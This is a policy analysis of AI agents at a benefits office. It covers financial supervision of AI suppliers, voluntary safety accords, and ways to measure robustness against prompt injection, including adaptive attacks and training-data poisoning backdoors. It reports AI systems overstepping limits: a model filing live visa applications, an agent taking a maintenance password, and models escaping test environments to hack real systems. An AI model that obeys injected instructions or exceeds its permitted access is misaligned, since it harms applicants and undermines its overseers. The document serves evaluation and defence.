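Since January 2025, DORA has required financial firms to manage their technology risks, report serious incidents, test their systems and keep a register of technology contracts. They also need an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical function. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the three authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, use the registers to identify suppliers on which the whole sector relies. The authorities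 then oversee those suppliers directly and assess whether the suppliers' risk management can keep services to financial firms running. They can inspect a supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

Under the UK's regime for "critical third parties", the Treasury can choose which suppliers the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, these regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for the suppliers. Suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical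 Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

Neither regime yet covers a company whose main business is developing AI models. The first EU list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms. The UK began in July 2026 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

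Several of the cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so supervisors may already have some influence over AI. But UK oversight covers only specific systemic services, and the announcements name the companies without listing those services. A model developer might also come under indirect scrutiny as a subcontractor. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggested that EU authorities could look at suppliers' suppliers by assessing how the designated companies manage subcontracting.

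The EU may soon go further. At a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that they expected specialist AI developers to come under direct DORA supervision (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). This would fit how financial firms now buy AI, since a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to UK financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

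A supervisor of AI developers would also have to consider that a model is harder to replace than a cloud service. Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once, so it can keep operating if one fails. A bank that switches to another developer's model gets different answers to the same questions and must test its system again before relying on it. Its exit plan therefore needs either a second model it has already tested or staff who can do the work without a model.

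The benefits office is not a financial firm, so neither regime protects it directly. It might gain a little if its agent runs on a supervised company's cloud, but its own contract will have to require rehearsals, prompt notice of failures and help with leaving the supplier.

### When the clerks have forgotten how

Critics argue that fallback plans decay. Thirteen clerks who could process post by hand in the agent's first year may be slow and unsure by its fifth, and most will have left by its tenth. The plan still lists all 13, but in an emergency nobody remembers where to enter the certificate number.

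Benefits offices have already had a similar problem. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) recalls the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when 24 million US workers lost their jobs. Many states' unemployment benefits ran on programs in COBOL, a computer language that few people still learned, so states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep the systems running. The shortage affected the main system rather than a fallback, but the cause was the same: people had stopped learning a skill that an essential service still needed. Retired clerks could fill a similar shortage in a benefits office, but only while some are still available.

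Price recommends training and skill-retention programmes for essential occupations, which would create a kind of reserve force. Refresher courses alone probably won't be enough, though, because few people take an exercise seriously when they never use the skill. It would be better for the 13 trained staff to process 50 real letters a day between them, about four each, chosen at random and handled without seeing what the agent proposed. This would take ten hours a day in total, slightly less than the work of two full-time clerks, and new recruits could learn the job in the same way.

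Managers will want to cut that cost first, since the agent may run for years without a serious failure. An impact tolerance helps protect the budget, because a manager who stops the practice has to either admit that the office can no longer meet its three-day limit or show in a rehearsal that it still can.

### Errors that interrupt nothing

The more serious objection is that continuity does not help people whom the AI harms while everything appears to be running normally. When the agent misreads the redesigned medical certificates, some applicants get too little money, but payments still go out on time and the servers keep running, so no rehearsed plan comes into effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but did not depend on modern AI, used an unlawful calculation to demand repayments from benefit recipients for years, and better backup arrangements would only have kept those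 demands going out.

Supervisors can partly answer this by broadening what the tolerance measures. UK rules require firms to state it as a length of time, but let them add other measures. The benefits office could add a limit of two working days for detecting any fault that affects at least 5% of letters, counted from the first wrong entry rather than the first complaint.

The office can meet this limit because staff can compare the agent's entries with those for the 50 letters that clerks process by hand. If a fault affects 5% of letters, a day's sample has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of including at least one of them, and two days' samples have a chance above 99%. Once the office finds the fault, it can use its log to identify every certificate the agent has read since the redesign, correct the files and pay what it owes.

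Rare errors are much harder to catch this way, just as an auditor who checks a small sample of letters would probably miss a few doctored ones. A single false address will almost certainly go unnoticed, so the office still needs its confirmation letters and its limits on the agent. It also needs a telephone number that a person answers, because the applicant whose rent has gone missing may be the only one who knows anything is wrong.

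## The view that voluntary standards should come first

A benefits office can cut its AI agent's permissions, practise working without it for a week and demand test results from its supplier without being legally required to. The US administration, much of the AI industry and some security specialists think most organisations should take such precautions voluntarily for now. Governments and industry would publish good practice, firms would adopt it and learn from the results, and legislators would write binding rules later, if at all.

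The White House's proposed national framework for AI would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). This approach also has support abroad. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", the news site MeriTalk reported. Later that year, all 20 members of the G20, including China, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which encourage countries to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new agencies.

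### The case for waiting

Attacks on agents change within months, but laws take years to pass and apply. The EU adopted Article 15 in 2024, and it will not apply to the benefits agent until December 2027. Meanwhile, NIST's taxonomy of attacks has gone from less than a page on agents to a separate index. Agencies can issue a voluntary document as soon as they agree on it, and replace it without a parliamentary vote. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation, and they expected new technical solutions to keep changing the details.

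Voluntary guidance isn't always updated quickly, though. NIST first published its main guide to incident response in 2004, and 13 years passed between its second revision in 2012 and its third in 2025, according to the timeline in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Frequent revision also has drawbacks. At NIST's January 2026 workshop on its Cyber AI Profile, one of the main themes was the profile's stability over time, presumably because a firm that builds its procedures on a document doesn't want to rebuild them every year.

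A rule made too early can also make a bad idea hard to drop. For years, standard security advice was to make staff change their passwords regularly. Many people made only small, predictable changes, such as "Summer1" to "Summer2". In 2017 NIST advised against routine changes, but the payment card industry's security standard kept a strict 90-day rule until 2024. Similarly, if a 2023 law had required AI suppliers to filter out known injection phrases, they might still be maintaining those filters instead of working on better designs, such as keeping tools away from the model that reads the letters. However, the card standard is a private document that merchants follow because their contracts require it, so avoiding legislation does not entirely avoid this problem.

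Compliance also takes up the time of people who would otherwise be looking for weaknesses. Suppose the agent's supplier has four security engineers and releases a new version every month, and each release requires six days' work on the compliance file. That comes to 72 days a year, or about 8% of the team's time, a loss that would matter to a small supplier but hardly to Google. How much of the time is wasted depends on what goes into the file. Listing threats and recording hostile tests, as the draft European standard requires, is security work, but rewriting the same facts for three regulators wastes the engineers' time.

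Finally, firms may be more open about their failures if they face no penalty for it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

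Aviation offers some support for this argument. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. But the law also requires airlines to report accidents, so the voluntary system works alongside a compulsory one. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at its May 2026 workshop, similarly distinguished information sharing, a continuing exchange that helps developers, researchers and governments learn, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a public authority.

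The administration has not been entirely consistent about this. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the visa applications by telling developers they must disclose incidents immediately. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. If companies expect to be punished for what they report, they will have less reason to volunteer anything the government would not otherwise discover.

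### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House has since listed xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, the most capable ones. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed to the dates in the table.

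| Layer | What the company promises | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
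| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The sequence is a little odd, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also committed to minimum *internal* standards, so an auditor could find that a company follows its own rules perfectly and that those rules are undemanding. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, which would make their audits easier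 to compare.

For the benefits office, the accord is most relevant to the agent that took a maintenance password, because the companies promise to watch for models that enter systems in unintended ways. It is less relevant to misread medical certificates or hidden lines in letters. It covers the office's agent only indirectly, and only if the supplier built the agent on a signatory's model. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell many organisations access to AI models, are not signatories.

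*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". The text is compatible with both attitudes, since it creates no new legal duties but acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The view is most persuasive when it allows for later legislation, because a legislator who waits a year could see which audits found real problems before deciding what to require.

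### What NIST heard about incidents

NIST IR 8621, the report on NIST's May 2026 workshop, came out by 2 November. It records what participants from government, industry and academia said about managing AI incidents, and places no obligations on anyone. According to NIST's summary, it covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This scope is broader than that of ordinary incident response, which deals mainly with intruders.

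The report found gaps in preparation and response, and identified further work on monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information and deciding who is responsible for what. Responsibility is the most pressing of these for the benefits office. If a clerk found forty files that the agent had closed without approval, the office would have the letters and case files, the supplier would have the agent's logs, and the developer of the underlying model might know whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. None of them could explain the incident alone, and each might assume that another was investigating. NIST wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should coordinate, but the office could specify each party's duties in its next contract without waiting for NIST.

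According to *AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides from the workshop, the agency plans to issue recommendations on misuse and malfunction in addition to the update to its incident response guidelines. The recommendations will focus on harm to national security and public safety. Thousands of wrong dates in benefit files might not be serious enough to count as either kind of harm, although they could hurt applicants more than many computer break-ins would.

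### How a voluntary standard gains force

Organisations often have to follow standards that no legislature has made compulsory. The clearest examples come from ordinary cybersecurity, where buyers, insurers and courts have had decades to get used to holding organisations to such standards. There seem to be few comparable examples involving AI agents so far.

A private contract is the simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding. The big card companies created the payment card standard in 2004, and shops must follow it under their agreements with their banks. A shop that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. A benefits office could similarly require its supplier to meet ETSI's standard. A single office might struggle to get such terms from a large company, but forty offices buying together would have a better chance.

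Government procurement can make a voluntary standard binding through contracts. NIST's publication SP 800-171 sets out how companies should protect sensitive government information, but does not bind anyone by itself. US defence contracts have required many suppliers to follow it since the end of 2017. One supplier, MORSECORP, reported a compliance score of 104 out of a possible 110, but a consultant later calculated the score as −142. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had violated the False Claims Act. Suppliers that make promises about security to win public contracts can therefore face a legal penalty even where no security statute applies to them.

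Insurers can make cover depend on particular safeguards. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, when it applied for cyber insurance. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. An insurer could likewise ask the agent's supplier whether a person confirms each change of address, but it would first need enough claims data to know which safeguards reduce losses.

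Courts use common practice and published standards as evidence of reasonable care, the level of caution the law expects of a sensible person or business. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available safeguard. If an applicant sued the supplier over a diverted payment, a published standard would help show what the supplier should have done. Having followed the standard would help the supplier's defence but would not guarantee its success.

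Existing consumer law may have a similar effect. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, holds companies responsible for what their AI agents do. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the administration's AI task force. Two years earlier, as a commissioner, he had objected to penalising the maker of an AI writing tool for fake reviews that customers could write with it. It is easier to hold a company responsible for an agent that acts on its behalf, since no customer shares the blame.

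All of these routes depend on a text that outsiders can read, because a small supplier cannot copy a secret standard, and an insurer or a judge cannot use one to decide whether the supplier was careful. An executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models, but the framework is confidential. In a September letter to Trump, ARI (2026) and other advocates urged the administration to publish it.

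### Keeping a promise when a rival might not

Critics expect companies to drop voluntary promises when the promises become expensive. Suppose two suppliers of benefits agents have both promised a month of hostile testing before each release. One quietly skips it and offers its new version a month early, and the benefits office can't see the difference. The other must then skip the testing too or risk losing the contract, even if both would prefer that everyone test. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that the White House Accord carries no penalties. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

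Supporters reply that even a company that cares only about money should keep its promise when the chance of being caught breaking it, multiplied by the resulting loss in customers and reputation, is greater than the gain. If skipping the tests is worth €2 million and exposure would cost €20 million, the company should run them whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%. Outside auditors increase that chance, and customers who care about safety increase the loss. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence when he signed the accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

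The reply is sound in principle, but both *p* and *L* may be small for the largest AI developers. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, for outside testing (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). They ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. It is reasonable to worry about a small pool of auditors who depend on a few clients, though a little-known tester can still be good at the job. Customers may also have little influence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems, so a customer who left one of them in protest had few alternatives.

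Internal safety teams have a different weakness, which is that managers can ignore them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a good argument for the accord's outside auditors and board committees, which give a safety team someone to tell besides the managers who want to release the product.

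Some companies want the government to go further. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development. Suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can use both rules and agreements to keep out smaller rivals. But the two requests are consistent. Either a law or a permitted agreement would let a careful company spend a month on testing without worrying that its competitors would overtake it in that time.

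## Can robustness against attack be measured well enough to certify?

The outside auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire will need a way to measure robustness against attack, and so will the authorities that enforce Article 15. The benefits office needs one too, because it would like its next contract to specify how often a hostile letter may fool the agent. Researchers use two main methods. They can prove mathematically that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, which they call certified robustness, or they can attack the system many times and count the successes.

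### A proof that covers small changes

Suppose the agent uses an image classifier to read the amount on a scanned payslip, and an attacker can add faint marks that make it read 900 as 300. With a technique called randomised smoothing, the supplier runs the classifier on thousands of copies of the scan, each with different random noise added, and the system returns the most common result. The attacker's marks are faint compared with the noise, so they can only slightly change how often each amount comes out.

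Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how little. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image is smaller than the radius

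R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier reads "900" on 90% of noisy copies and "300" on the other 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual pixels. On a greyscale scan with brightness from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 to one pixel or 0.064 to each of a hundred pixels.

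More noise gives a larger radius if the classifier stays equally sure of its answer, but it also makes the payslip harder to read. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was provably correct on 49% of images for every change smaller than 0.5. For changes up to 3.0, the figure fell to 12%, and the classifier that achieved it correctly labelled only 44% of unaltered images. Later methods have improved on these results.

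The guarantee also depends on sampling, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies produce the same answer, the sample shows only that pA is above about 0.9999, which limits the radius to roughly 3.8σ. The certificate also covers only whether the answer is stable, so if the classifier misreads 900 as 800, smoothing will reliably keep the answer at 800.

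### Why the proof does not cover a letter

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase may change every word and preserve it. Some researchers have adapted the idea to text by counting word substitutions, and *Lost in Vagueness* cites work that looks for the largest "safe radius" around a given text. A supplier might use such a method to show that swapping a few words for synonyms won't change how the agent classifies a letter, but the result wouldn't cover a letter to which a fraudster had added a whole sentence.

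Extending the radius to cover added sentences would defeat the purpose of the agent. The proof guarantees the same output for every input within the radius, but the agent should respond differently when an applicant adds a sentence about a new address. An honest letter and a fraudulent one may even be identical word for word, in which case nothing in the text can distinguish them.

Agents are a further problem because the theorem applies to a system that picks one label from a fixed list, while an agent takes a series of actions, and the result of each becomes part of its next input. The sampling would also require a lot of computation. With 1,200 letters a day and 100,000 noisy copies of each, the office would have to run the model 120 million times a day, for a guarantee against attacks that few fraudsters would attempt.

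### One model, seven success rates

For agents, testing is the only remaining option. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. The rate differs greatly depending on whether it is calculated over attempts or tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, is a good example because several groups tested it. The largest test was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful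 action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table compares that 0.5% with other rates for the same model. The first three come from Dziemian and colleagues, the next two from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last two from an Anthropic post about its browser agent.

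| What the testers counted | Rate for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts in the public competition | 0.5% |
| Competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Successes when testers reran attacks that had beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Successes with one very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Successes within 100 such attempts | 63% |
| Successes against the browser agent without added safeguards | 8.0% |
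| Successes against the browser agent with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

One supplier could truthfully advertise 0.5% and a competitor 63%. The second row may be the most informative for the benefits office, because it shows that the low average came from many scenarios in which no attacker succeeded and 13 in which at least one did. If changing an address resembles one of those 13, the low average should give the office little reassurance.

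The attack success rates in every row do not measure how much harm an attack does, so hiding an urgent email counts as much as sending the rent to a fraudster. They also do not measure useful work, so an agent that refused to open any letter would score 0%, the best possible result.

### Two hundred letters and three hundred tests

Suppose the office's agent matches the lowest attack success rate in the competition, 0.5% per attempt, and fraudsters send it 200 hostile letters over a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%, so even at this low rate per letter, the office should expect to lose a payment in most years.

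Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed fifty times has probably picked a hard one. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for its successor, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would make at least one success in 200 independent attempts practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%.

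This helps the office less than it might seem, because a fraudster can reuse or sell any wording that works. In the competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues saw no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The 63% is best treated as a rough indication of how small success rates add up over many attempts.

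When every test attack fails, the results only put an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean tests rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* clean tests rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is impressive, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. To show that fewer than one hostile letter in 10,000 succeeds, the supplier would need about 30,000 clean tests.

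All of this assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks the office will face. Nobody can draw such a sample, because fraudsters have not yet written the letters they will send next year. Willison (2026) made this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an AI assistant had all failed. The formula would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for attempts by people like those who took part. Willison still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

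### Attackers who know the defence

The strongest evidence that ordinary tests mislead comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper examines 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

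Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Their automated attacks run in a loop in which a program proposes attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences add instructions that remind the model which task is the user's. Fixed attacks beat these as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Separate programs that scan text for attacks did little better, although one limited the success rate to 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, automated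 search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

A test can make a defence look better than it is if the testers don't know how the defence works. For example, a defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden task, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, while those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

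Unlike a benefits fraudster, the attackers in this study had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, could see a filter's suspicion score for each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, but did not measure the resources needed to break it. A filter that stops nine out of ten careless fraudsters has some value, and the researchers acknowledge that such filters can block unsophisticated attacks. But a supplier that reports a 1% attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks has measured very little of its system's robustness.

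Fixed lists can also make systems look worse than they are. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK institute ran an earlier competition with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 60,000 successes, including at least one against every model for every forbidden behaviour. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of behaviours, and within 10 to 100 attempts nearly all the agents had failed on most behaviours. These attacks were chosen because they had already worked, so the results don't show how often an average attacker would succeed.

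The competition's average attack success rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average of 12.7%, presumably because its formula divides by user sessions. Under that formula, the success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones. The indirect figure is more relevant to an office whose agent reads letters from strangers.

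The choice of attacks in a fixed list can decide whether a system passes a test. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the ones that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. The ones that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A supplier could therefore pass a test made up of real, recently successful attacks by collecting them from a model that is easy to attack.

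### Two hundred and fifty documents

Testing the model on letters does not reveal whether somebody tampered with it before the office bought it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much training data an attacker has to control. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

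The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents in the training data, but 100 were not enough. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced nonsense. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference to the attack. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

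Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make attacks on large models impractical. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, a supplier's assurance that it has checked 99.9% of its training data means little, because the unchecked 0.1% of a large collection could contain far more than 250 poisoned documents. The result also held when the researchers adapted an existing model with a smaller dataset, where poisoned examples trained it to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. This is closer to the benefits office's situation, where somebody might slip doctored letters into the sample the supplier uses to adapt its model.

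If the trigger is two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, testers have 2.5 billion ordered pairs to try. The poisoned models also behaved normally when Souly and colleagues gave them phrases similar to the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would have seen nothing unusual.

The experiments are limited because today's leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a crude goal for an attack. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened a related backdoor that made models switch from English to German, though the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Even so, a certificate for the finished agent should not claim to cover poisoning based only on tests with hostile letters. The evidence has to come from records of where the training data came from and who could change it.

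### What the 2026 results can support

AI companies now publish more of these figures, and the best disclosures show why the headline number should be read carefully. In September 2026, Anthropic reported two kinds of test in its system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1. The first used a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others.

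The second test used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. It had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. Extra safeguards, which check incoming text for planted instructions, reduced this to 18. In the fixed test, the success rate for coding attacks was 0.3% within 15 attempts. Anthropic warns that fixed test sets can provide a "false sense of security".

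It also points out that the second test favoured the attacker, which could practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker would know the target less well and risk detection with every attempt. But Gray Swan ran the attacker unchanged against Fable 5.1, and one that kept learning from that model's responses might have done better still.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. In the same coding test, attackers beat Claude Sonnet 5 without its "thinking" mode in 4 of 40 scenarios when the extra safeguards were off and in 7 when they were on. The safeguards are very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference is probably chance. If certification had allowed attackers to succeed in at most 5 scenarios, the model would have passed without the extra safeguards and failed with them.

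It also isn't always clear which model or setting a test measured. Some of Anthropic's safeguards pass risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which received about half of the coding runs in the fixed test. A certificate for Fable 5.1 would therefore partly describe Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also found that some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had been thinking. To its credit, Anthropic discloses both facts in the system card.

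Scores go out of date quickly. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September system card gives 4.8% for the same model on that test. Between the two reports, the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic changed the set-up so that the older model could take over. The change in attacks is the likelier cause of the increase. If the benefits office had set a limit of 3%, the same product would have passed at release and failed in September.

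Comparing companies is harder still. OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where higher is better, against known attacks on the model's connections to other services. The previous model scored 0.998, so the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat contrasted OpenAI's result with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, which covered four kinds of use and an attacker that adapts. Attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Because the tests differed, a buyer can't tell from these numbers which product is safer.

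It also matters who writes the summary. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the card disclosed that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection, but placed this under a reassuring headline. The analysis describes similar declines in OpenAI's documents and calls the problem industry-wide.

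None of these figures comes from testing an agent that reads official post. The closest match may be *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models on industrial paperwork such as customs classification and procurement. Of 3,000 planted injections, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Attacks meant to make the model record false information succeeded most often, at rates from 74% to 97% depending on the task. Getting an agent to enter a false address in a benefits file would be an attack of this kind. The office would be unwise to assume that a 1% attack success rate in someone else's coding test applies to its letters.

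### What the standards ask testers to do

The international series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, is mainly about choosing a method. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts the available methods into statistical measurement, mathematical proof and practical trials. It lists metrics such as precision (the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly) and recall (the share of real cases that the system finds). Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, meaning proofs about a network's behaviour over a range of inputs. Part 3 is still in preparation, and *Lost in Vagueness* expects it to add tests and metrics, though only for neural networks.

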